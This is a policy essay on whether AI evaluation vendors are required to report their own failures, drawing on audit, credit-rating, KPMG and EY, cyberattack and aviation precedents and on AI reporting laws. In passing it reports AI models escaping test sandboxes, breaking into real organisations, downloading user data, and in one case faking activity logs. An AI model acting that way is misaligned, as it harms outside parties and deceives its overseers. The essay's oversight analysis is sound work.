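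The share of readings that met the legal standard barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

### Which part of the package worked

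Each plant in the treatment group got the new rules as a package, so a comparison with the control group can't show which part caused the effect. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent numbers. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, they would still gain business from a reputation for leniency, even if their work was occasionally checked.

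The bonuses started a year after the rest of the reforms, so there is some separate evidence of their effect. When they began, reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for earlier trends and for changes at the control plants. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but anything else that changed for the treated plants at the start of that year could also explain the rise. The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

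In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the results. This finding is the most clearly relevant to AI evaluation because it shows that the same inspectors can report differently when the terms of their work change. An AI vendor's staff therefore needn't be unusually dishonest for the vendor to stay silent about a failure.

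The auditors were mostly hiding their clients' pollution, as the clients wanted. But some were probably hiding failures of their own too. The average fee at the control plants was well below the researchers' estimate of what it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors must have reported measurements they never made. An AI vendor that claimed to have reviewed all its logs but had only skimmed a few would also be reporting work it hadn't done, and a client who liked the result might never ask how many logs it had reviewed.

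Back-checks could work for AI tests, since a second evaluator could inspect the test environment or repeat some of the runs. They would be especially good at finding faults that persist from one evaluation to the next. If each evaluation had a 20% chance of a check that would notice an open internet connection, the chance of the fault going unnoticed through ten evaluations would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But the checker would have to look for the right fault, and Anthropic and Irregular both overlooked the open connection for months.

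Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to carry out the same standard measurements, while frontier AI has only a few vendors, with different specialities. Duflo and colleagues suggested that longer assignments might be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's systems, as an AI evaluator usually does. They also warned that their findings might not apply to other industries. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, and without that threat more honest reports might not have reduced pollution.

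### Competition among credit rating agencies

The history of credit ratings gives some reason to doubt that having more evaluation vendors would cause those that hide their failures to lose work to more honest rivals. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the ratings market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third of them by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared the older agencies' ratings under more and less competition.

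Credit ratings got worse where competition increased. Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and their grades became less closely related to the yields investors demanded on the bonds. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one estimate, where Fitch's market share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

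The change in ratings does not seem to have arisen because defaults were harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, since Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well there. Fitch's growth was also unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Companies could not have caused the change by seeking a more favorable rating from another agency, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so agencies put less effort into protecting it.

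Economists have argued over this explanation. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and considered the opposing view, that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

Competition has had better effects in other markets. Becker and Milbourn mention one study in which ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered the market, and another that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Stock analysts get their income indirectly from the investors who use their advice, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to test.

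AI evaluation has features of both markets. The developer usually pays, as a bond issuer does. A break-in can come to light within days, but a wrong score may go unnoticed for much longer. Adding a second vendor to a speciality that has only one could be useful, particularly if it checked the first vendor's work. However, several vendors competing to please the same few developers might be less candid than the present ones.

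Developers can also shop around more easily than bond issuers. A rating agency can rate a company's bonds from its public accounts without its cooperation, but nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. The ratings study may therefore understate the harm that extra vendors could do. However, it measured the accuracy of the ratings, not whether agencies admitted their mistakes.

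### KPMG's stolen inspection lists

American accounting firms give more direct evidence about inspectors who conceal their own poor work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, inspects some of the firms' audits of public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can punish the firms for misconduct.

The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits it inspected in 2013 at KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), the firm then hired a PCAOB official, Brian Sweet, who brought a confidential list of the audits the board planned to inspect in 2015. By then, KPMG had locked nearly all the files for those audits, and the SEC found no sign that anyone had changed them.

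In March 2016 a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients on the next inspection list. KPMG had already issued its reports on their accounts, but it had 45 days to assemble the final files and could still change them. Senior partners had staff review the files for seven of the banks on the list and suggest revisions. One partner hid the purpose by telling colleagues that the reviews were routine and covered all 35 audits in a monitoring programme.

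The scheme was very effective. The inspectors did not criticize KPMG's auditing of the banks' allowances for bad loans, which had been a persistent weakness. They even said that two of the audits Sweet had reviewed were unusually good. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six of them.

KPMG's partners obtained another list in 2017, while the audits were still under way. This time Sweet warned a colleague, who began to suspect that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, and management reported the matter to the PCAOB. KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay $50 million, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams. Some auditors had lowered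 the pass mark enough to pass with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. The PCAOB (2022) later fined KPMG's former vice chair of audit $100,000 for supervisory failures.

The case shows that inspectors who sell their services will sometimes take great risks to conceal bad work. It is weaker evidence that they do so to keep customers, because the partners were mainly worried about criticism from regulators, though a former partner did try to use other confidential PCAOB material to win a Spanish bank's business. Working for a public-interest body does not guarantee integrity either, since the stolen lists came from employees of the PCAOB, which has no audits to sell.

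Anyone who spot-checks AI evaluators would need to keep secret which tests they had chosen to check, and secure the logs before the evaluator found out. KPMG later cut the time for locking its files from 45 days to two business days. No comparable board is currently known to inspect AI evaluation vendors, so a vendor that wants to conceal a failure can leave it out of its public statements without needing to steal an inspection list.

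### EY's answer to the SEC

EY, another of the largest accounting firms, concealed exam cheating mostly by omission. In June 2019, the same month it penalised KPMG, the SEC asked EY about cheating on exams. In its reply of 20 June, EY conveyed that it had no current problem. Bramwell (2022) reports in *EY Nailed With Record $100 Million Fine From the SEC* that the firm had received a tip the day before about an answer key for an ethics exam, and left it out of the reply.

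EY then investigated and confirmed that staff had cheated. The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) reports that the firm admitted in a settlement that it still hadn't corrected its reply, even after its senior lawyers discussed the matter with senior management. Almost 50 employees had shared answer keys for the ethics exam between 2017 and 2021, and hundreds more had cheated on other courses, according to Bloomberg News' *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters*.

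EY did report the cheating to the PCAOB, which told the SEC, as SEC Commissioner Peirce (2022) described in a separate statement on the case. The SEC learned of it almost nine months after its inquiry, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2022). An inspector can therefore be frank with one authority while leaving another with a false impression.

EY's $100 million penalty was twice KPMG's and the largest the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm. Some of it presumably punished the misleading reply, but a single sum covered both the reply and the cheating, so we don't know how much was for the reply. The SEC had the power to investigate and fine EY, whereas Irregular could decline to answer The Record's question about other affected customers without legal penalty.

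The EY case suggests that a regulator should ask vendors exactly what they mean by phrases like Irregular's "no current open issues", and require them to correct an answer that turns out to be wrong. Irregular's statement sounds similar to what EY told the SEC, which EY admitted was misleading. However, nobody has shown that Irregular's statement was false, and Irregular had already acknowledged the underlying fault.

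Neither case shows how common concealment is, since the public hears mainly about the firms that regulators catch. Both also involved misconduct, whereas the AI failures of 2026 seem to have been accidents. People may find it easier to admit to an accident, but a vendor whose accident damaged a third party's systems has more reason to fear a compensation claim than a firm whose staff copied exam answers.

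### What the PCAOB keeps private

The public part of a PCAOB inspection report describes deficient audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of the audit firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises staff and checks its own work, go into a private part. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the board, these criticisms stay private unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date.

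This gives a firm a good reason to fix its weaknesses. It may also make the firm more willing to discuss them with inspectors, because an admission won't immediately reach its customers and rivals. But outsiders can't distinguish a firm with sound controls from one that repaired a serious weakness in the eleventh month, and clients may go on relying on poor work in the meantime.

If a similar board had criticised Irregular's network checks in a report dated 14 August 2026 and given it a year to improve them, the public would have heard nothing from the board before August 2027, and might never have heard anything. That seems reasonable for a weakness that hasn't yet hurt anyone, but a company whose passwords a model has stolen needs to know immediately. The PCAOB's rule would therefore suit problems with an evaluator's general procedures much better than containment failures.

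Private inspection also works only if the inspectors see the evaluator's normal work, and not files like the ones KPMG revised in 2016.

### Companies that hid cyberattacks

Many companies that aren't inspectors also have to decide whether to admit a failure. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied 276 cyberattacks on American public companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases someone else revealed the attack after the company had known about it for at least two days and said nothing. The companies described the other 86 attacks as immaterial, or didn't respond to reports of them.

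In the month after a company disclosed an attack, its share price fell by an average of 0.72% relative to the market, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The average fall was 3.56% when outsiders exposed an attack that the company had withheld.

Investors reacted five times as strongly to attacks that companies hid as to those they disclosed, but this difference can't be attributed to concealment alone because the hidden attacks were also worse. They averaged 4.9 on a severity scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.3 for disclosed attacks. This fits Dye's theory that managers disclose mildly bad news and withhold the rest.

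Amir and colleagues tried to separate the cost of the attack from the cost of hiding it. Among 38 companies that had estimated their losses, hiding an attack was associated with an extra fall in share price of about 2.3% in the first few days, but the sample was small. Another test used differences in state disclosure laws to account for companies' own reasons for staying silent. It showed no negative effect from withholding, and its estimate for the first few days was so implausibly large and positive that the method was probably too imprecise to settle the question. The study is therefore much better evidence that companies hide their worst attacks than that investors punish them for hiding.

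The researchers also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers decide to disclose. They assumed that the losses from disclosed attacks were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would admit to. That largest loss is then twice the average of 0.72%, or 1.44%. If investors believe there is a probability p that the company is hiding an attack, its share price already reflects an expected loss of p × 3.56%. Silence and disclosure are equally costly when

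p = 1.44 / 3.56 ≈ 0.40

On this estimate, managers disclose an attack only when investors already think there is at least a 40% chance of one. That threshold rises to 69% if the estimate uses the companies' own damage figures instead of share prices, and could be as low as 20% if the losses weren't evenly spread.

In June 2026, few people outside the AI companies would have put the chance of a hidden break-in near 40%. Evaluation vendors also get less scrutiny than public companies. In the study, an average of about 14 stock analysts followed the companies that disclosed attacks, compared with 10 for those that withheld them. Irregular is privately owned, so it has no public share price that could fall.

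The comparison is imperfect because these companies were the victims of the attacks, as METR was when an intruder stole its key. A vendor whose test harms an outsider also risks the outsider going public. However, a public company that hides a serious attack may be breaking securities law, so it has a legal reason to disclose the attack, which a private vendor may lack.

In a summary for a Columbia Law School blog, Amir and colleagues suggested that regulators consider tightening disclosure requirements. Their data modestly support this. Companies incorporated in states that required them to report certain breaches to the attorney general withheld 12% of attacks, compared with 19% for those incorporated elsewhere. But only 51 of the attacks were on companies in the stricter states, so the difference could be due to chance.

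## Who the law requires to report an evaluation failure

An evaluation vendor whose test leads to a break-in usually breaks no reporting rule by staying silent, unlike a public company that hides a serious cyberattack. The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union place the duty to report on developers. They also define a reportable incident so narrowly that developers may not have had to report the break-ins of 2026 either. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no breakout had clearly met the definition in any of the American state laws by the end of November.

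| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developer of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
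| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the personal data | Data protection regulator | 72 hours where feasible |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to report "any critical safety incident pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Under that wording, a developer would have to report an incident even if a vendor ran the test. But Irregular, AISI and METR don't train frontier models, so the law doesn't require them to report anything.

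Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Two, tampering with or stealing a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

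On the known facts, none of the break-ins from Irregular's tests fits any of these kinds. They injured nobody, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models attacked outside systems, not their developers' monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closer to the fourth kind because, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

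KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading of the law seems too broad. The exclusion is in the clause on deception and applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. A hacking test can therefore produce a reportable incident, but only if the harm is severe enough.

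If the law had covered break-ins, it would have made the most difference in Google's case. Irregular told the developers in late July, so Google's report would have been due by mid-August. Google told the public on 18 September, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

However, a report to the state might not have reached the public any sooner. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the versions legislators see may be redacted to protect trade secrets. The state must publish anonymised totals every year, starting on 1 January 2027. If officials decide that nothing in 2026 met the threshold, the first totals may omit the summer's break-ins.

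Irregular could have reported voluntarily, since SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents. But the state only has to review developers' reports. A vendor that reported its client's incident would also take a commercial risk because, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* pointed out, the law doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation.

New York's amended RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. So does Illinois' SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta found that both use essentially California's definition, so they will mostly produce faster reports of the same very rare events. New York legislators also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protection from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

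### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's definition of a serious incident is somewhat wider. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, "serious harm to property or the environment", and infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the model's provider, meaning its developer, to report such incidents, but again places no such duty on a vendor.

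The part about fundamental rights probably provides the best argument that Anthropic had something to report. EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, and Anthropic said in September that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk from one of the sites it broke into. If any of those users were in Europe, the download might count. The case for serious harm to property is weaker. The model deleted some records, but there is no public evidence that the loss was serious. Fischer and Presta noted that the definition arguably doesn't even cover the attack on Hugging Face.

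Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes cyberattacks, so a break-in during a vendor's test could fall within it, though the developer would have to judge whether the breach was serious.

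Anthropic had found three incidents by 24 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 29 July, one day before it told the public. OpenAI learned of its own case at Irregular on 29 July, so the same deadline would have expired on 3 August, also one day before it told the public. Neither company is known to have filed a formal report on those cases by then. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it had only the Act's vaguer deadline.

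Developers seem unsure what they have to report. OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face and later filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv also reported that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

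In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The request to Anthropic concerned the incidents in Irregular's environments, in which Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations, and external evaluation was one of its topics. The AI Office was therefore asking Anthropic, the client, about a fault in its vendor's product, and Anthropic's answers will depend partly on what Irregular has told it.

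### Data-breach law and criminal investigations

Data protection law binds vendors directly, but mainly when they lose a client's data. The GDPR requires a supplier (the processor) to tell its client (the controller) about a personal data breach. This rule would apply if, for example, a thief copied personal data that Anthropic had given Irregular for a test.

In the summer's incidents, the data belonged to third parties. The owner of the website that Opus 4.7 attacked was the controller of its users' data, and Irregular had never worked for it, so the processor rule didn't require Irregular to warn the owner. The owner might have had to report the breach to a regulator, but its 72 hours would start only when it became aware of the breach. At least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed anything, and in such a case the law puts the duty to report only on the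 party that doesn't know about the breach.

American breach-notification laws have much the same gap. California, for example, requires a hacked business to tell the people whose personal information an intruder took. A company that stores such data for someone else must tell the data's owner. Neither requirement covers a tester that breaks into an unrelated company. Most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, as Fischer and Presta observed, so these laws often wouldn't apply to anyone. They probably wouldn't have applied to METR's stolen key or its exposed model data either.

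Criminal law is also a poor fit. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and nobody at Irregular or its customers is known to have intended that. When Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in August whether law enforcement had contacted them, none answered. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, but it concerns OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. No regulator or police force is publicly known to have taken action against Irregular or Trajectory Labs.

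### Federal proposals

No federal law clearly requires even developers to report breakouts, but the White House has pressed them to do so. In October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This followed Anthropic's admission that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a reporting process. However, the declaration isn't a statute, and it addressed developers, not their vendors.

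The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would widen the definition considerably. It copies most of California's wording but counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody gets hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report to the Commerce Department after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Late or missing reports could cost it up to $1 million a day.

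The bill would almost certainly cover the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular's cases are harder to classify because the bill doesn't define loss of control. A model that is told to hack a fictional company and attacks a real one of the same name is arguably following its instructions against the wrong target. Anthropic leaned towards this reading in its first account, which called the incidents closer to an operational failure. If the model recognises that the company is real and continues anyway, as Opus 4.7 did, that looks more like a loss of control.

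The 72 hours would start only when the developer learned the facts, and the bill's reporting rules would not require an ordinary vendor to tell the developer. If a vendor discovered a break-in on 1 March and told the developer on 20 March, the developer could report it as late as 23 March, 22 days after the discovery, without either company breaking the rules.

The bill would license some evaluators, called independent verification organisations, and give them their own reporting duties, mostly about developers' failures. A licensed evaluator would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce, and seven days to report that an earlier finding about a developer's safety was no longer valid.

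That second duty would cover some of the evaluator's own mistakes. If an evaluator had concluded that a developer was managing its risks adequately, then found a scoring error that overturned the conclusion, it would have to say so within a week. An open internet connection might not change any conclusion about the developer, in which case the evaluator could leave it out. Licensed evaluators' subcontractors would have the same duties, but a vendor that a developer hired directly for ordinary testing wouldn't.

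LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. According to BillTrack50, the bill would override new state requirements on incident reporting, so enacting it could also remove existing duties.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, is narrower on this point. It would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of completing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Such a risk has to meet roughly California's threshold for catastrophic harm, so a break-in at a small website wouldn't qualify. The 72 hours start when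 the assessment ends, even if the evaluator discovered the risk earlier.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised Anthropic's draft bill as much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, but thought its provisions on containment failure were better. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws. None of the evaluator duties described in the coverage would require a vendor to report its own failed test.

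### Should vendors have to report directly?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommended that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would correct the definitions of a reportable incident, but if only developers have to report, a regulator will still hear about a vendor's fault from each affected client separately.

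If vendors had to report failures directly to the regulator, it would learn much sooner how many developers were affected. Irregular says it had told all the relevant developers by the end of July. With a 72-hour deadline for vendors, a regulator could have known in early August that the fault had affected four developers, about six weeks before the public did. It could then have asked Google for its report and warned other evaluators to check their network connections while they were still running tests.

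The victims would gain even more from a statutory duty to notify them, because confidentiality agreements commonly make an exception for disclosures the law requires. A vendor could then warn them even if its contract otherwise prohibited it.

The most serious objection to a reporting duty is that, like a harsh penalty for concealment, it could discourage vendors from looking for faults. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a one in five chance that its old logs contain evidence of a break-in, and that reporting one would cost it $10 million in legal claims and lost work. Searching the logs then has an expected cost of $2 million, plus the cost of the search itself.

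Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring vendors to keep their logs and to search them whenever a client finds a fault. GovAI made a related proposal that rules specify which data developers must preserve. It also suggested trying safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly.

A safe harbour from regulatory fines is easier to justify than one from victims' claims. The Commission already tells developers that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, but a victim can still sue. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators immunity from most claims over catastrophic losses, but this wouldn't protect a vendor from a claim by the owner of a hacked website. Vendors shouldn't be immune from such claims, because an innocent company would then have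 to pay for the vendor's mistake.

Duplicate reports are a smaller worry. The fault at Irregular would have produced five reports, one from the vendor and one from each of four developers. A regulator could match them if each named the vendor and the test environment. It could also learn from any differences, for instance by asking why Irregular and Anthropic disagreed about the number of scenarios.

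The objection that reports expose security details is stronger. A description of how a model broke into a system could help the next attacker, and a government database of unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. But a first report doesn't need that detail. Developers filling out California's form give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They can provide the technical account after the victim has repaired its systems.

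A form that short wouldn't burden even a small evaluator much. Deciding whether an incident qualifies would take more effort, particularly for a group without a lawyer. New York's act exempts academic research, and a law on evaluators could also exempt groups that test only public models with their safeguards on. But it would be a mistake to exempt evaluators for having few employees. Irregular had only about 50, and a team of three could do as much damage if it had an unreleased model, no filters and an open internet connection.

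On balance, the case for a legal duty to report is strong when a test has affected an outsider's systems, because the victim can't protect itself unless it is told. The case is weaker for near misses and measurement errors, where reporting mainly helps other evaluators learn. Those reports depend more on a vendor's willingness to look for problems, which penalties could easily discourage.

### How aviation separates accidents from near misses

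For half a century, American aviation has had different rules for accidents and near misses. An aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident or certain serious incidents. The NTSB investigates and publishes detailed findings, including the cause. It has no power to punish anyone, and a court can't admit its accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence.

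The confidential part of the system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. AI evaluation had a comparable problem in 2026, when one client's discovery of a failure could protect other clients only if somebody told them.

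The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme for near misses in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports the following year. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, add the report to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards.

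In return, the FAA won't normally fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

An equivalent of the NTSB rule for evaluators would have covered all the known break-ins from Irregular's tests. Irregular would have had to report them promptly, and an independent body would eventually have published who opened the internet connection and how long it had been open. The confidential channel would have been useful earlier. If an engineer had noticed in January, before any model used the connection, that a supposedly offline machine could reach the internet, a confidential report could have led to a warning for every evaluator with a similar setup.

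Two features of aviation would be hard to copy. The FAA's promise is worth something to pilots because they have licences to lose. Evaluation vendors currently need no licence, and they mostly fear losing customers, which no regulator can promise to prevent. Confidentiality would protect them more, but it is also harder to provide. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are tens of thousands of airline pilots, but a report about a vendor that tests hacking for four frontier developers would identify Irregular even with its name removed.

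A regulator could deal with this by publishing only the lesson from a near miss, such as a warning to check invented company names against real domains, and keeping the report itself private. That would help other evaluators, but customers wouldn't learn which vendor had the problem. It also wouldn't produce a reliable count, since people who report voluntarily aren't a representative sample. NASA says the same about its own database. A falling number of reports could mean that tests had become safer or that vendors had stopped reporting.

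Confidential reports to a regulator therefore spread lessons fastest, but public reports are more useful to customers choosing a vendor and to anyone trying to judge whether vendors disclose less than other evaluators do. California's system gives the public little of either benefit because the state keeps individual reports secret, even for incidents serious enough to require one. An accident rule like aviation's would keep the first notice short and private, then require a public account with the vendor's name, the dates, the number of systems affected and the cause.

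## Accreditation, licensing and changes to how evaluators are paid

A duty to report applies only after a test has gone wrong. Several groups want governments or the industry to act earlier, by deciding who may test frontier models or by changing who hires and pays the testers. Most of their proposals are meant to make findings about developers more trustworthy, and few directly address an evaluator's own mistakes.

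### How accreditation works

Accrediting bodies assess testing laboratories, such as those that check drinking water or toys, against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. It covers staff competence, the condition of equipment, the validity of methods, record keeping and resistance to commercial pressure. A laboratory applies to an accrediting body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and lists the tests it wants accredited. Assessors read the laboratory's procedures, interview staff, watch some of the tests and trace a sample of old results back through the records. The laboratory must correct any shortcomings, and people who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit it.

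UKAS normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment every fourth year. It can suspend or withdraw the accreditation, or narrow it to exclude tests that the laboratory no longer does well. A laboratory can usually stay in business without accreditation, so the threat of losing it matters only if customers or regulators require it.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to tell its customers about faulty work in some cases. A laboratory that discovers a fault must decide, based on the risk, whether to stop testing or hold back reports. It must also assess whether the fault affected earlier results and, "where necessary", notify the customer and recall the work. But the laboratory judges when that is necessary, and it has no corresponding duty to the public or to third parties harmed by the test. The standard also requires it to keep customers' information confidential unless they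 agree to its release or the law requires disclosure.

The related standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, has stricter rules on independence. Under its 2012 edition, the most independent class of inspector may not design, make, supply or maintain the things it inspects. Irregular might not qualify for that class, since it also helps train its customers' models.

Neither standard was written for tests of AI models that attack computer networks, so an accrediting body would need additional criteria. The British government considered the problem in a roadmap for AI assurance published in September 2025. AI assurance is the wider business of checking AI systems, most of them much less dangerous than an unreleased frontier model. The firms in it have little in common. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, reports in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that some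 try to break systems, some bring in doctors or insurance adjusters to judge them, and others sell testing software.

The government preferred to begin with individual professionals, through a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could lead to certification. It was more cautious about accrediting firms while technical standards were still developing. Evaluators would not have to follow a voluntary code, even if it called for candor about their failures.

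### Private regulators with a government licence

Many American proposals would have governments license private organisations to check developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, calls the idea "regulatory markets". The government sets the safety outcomes it wants, licensed private regulators compete to provide oversight, and developers must buy it from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in which developers that met a private body's standard would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with their models. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how Fathom turned Ball's approach into model legislation.

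Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve.

State legislatures have moved slowly. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, failed this session. Virginia told a state commission to study the idea. Connecticut went furthest, with a pilot programme that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five verification organisations. A certificate from one of these organisations would help a developer in court but not fully protect it.

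Under the independent verification scheme, licensed organisations develop the technical criteria themselves, according to a handout from the Minnesota House of Representatives. This makes the roles less separate than Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promises, which is that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter will be three separate entities. A verifier that writes its own criteria has some freedom to leave out its own weak spots, so much depends on how carefully the state reads the criteria before it grants a licence.

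### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

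Under the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a licence applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, names its subcontractors and explains how it will keep up with the technology. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if the plan proved misleading, if the organisation lost its independence or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Each developer's verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

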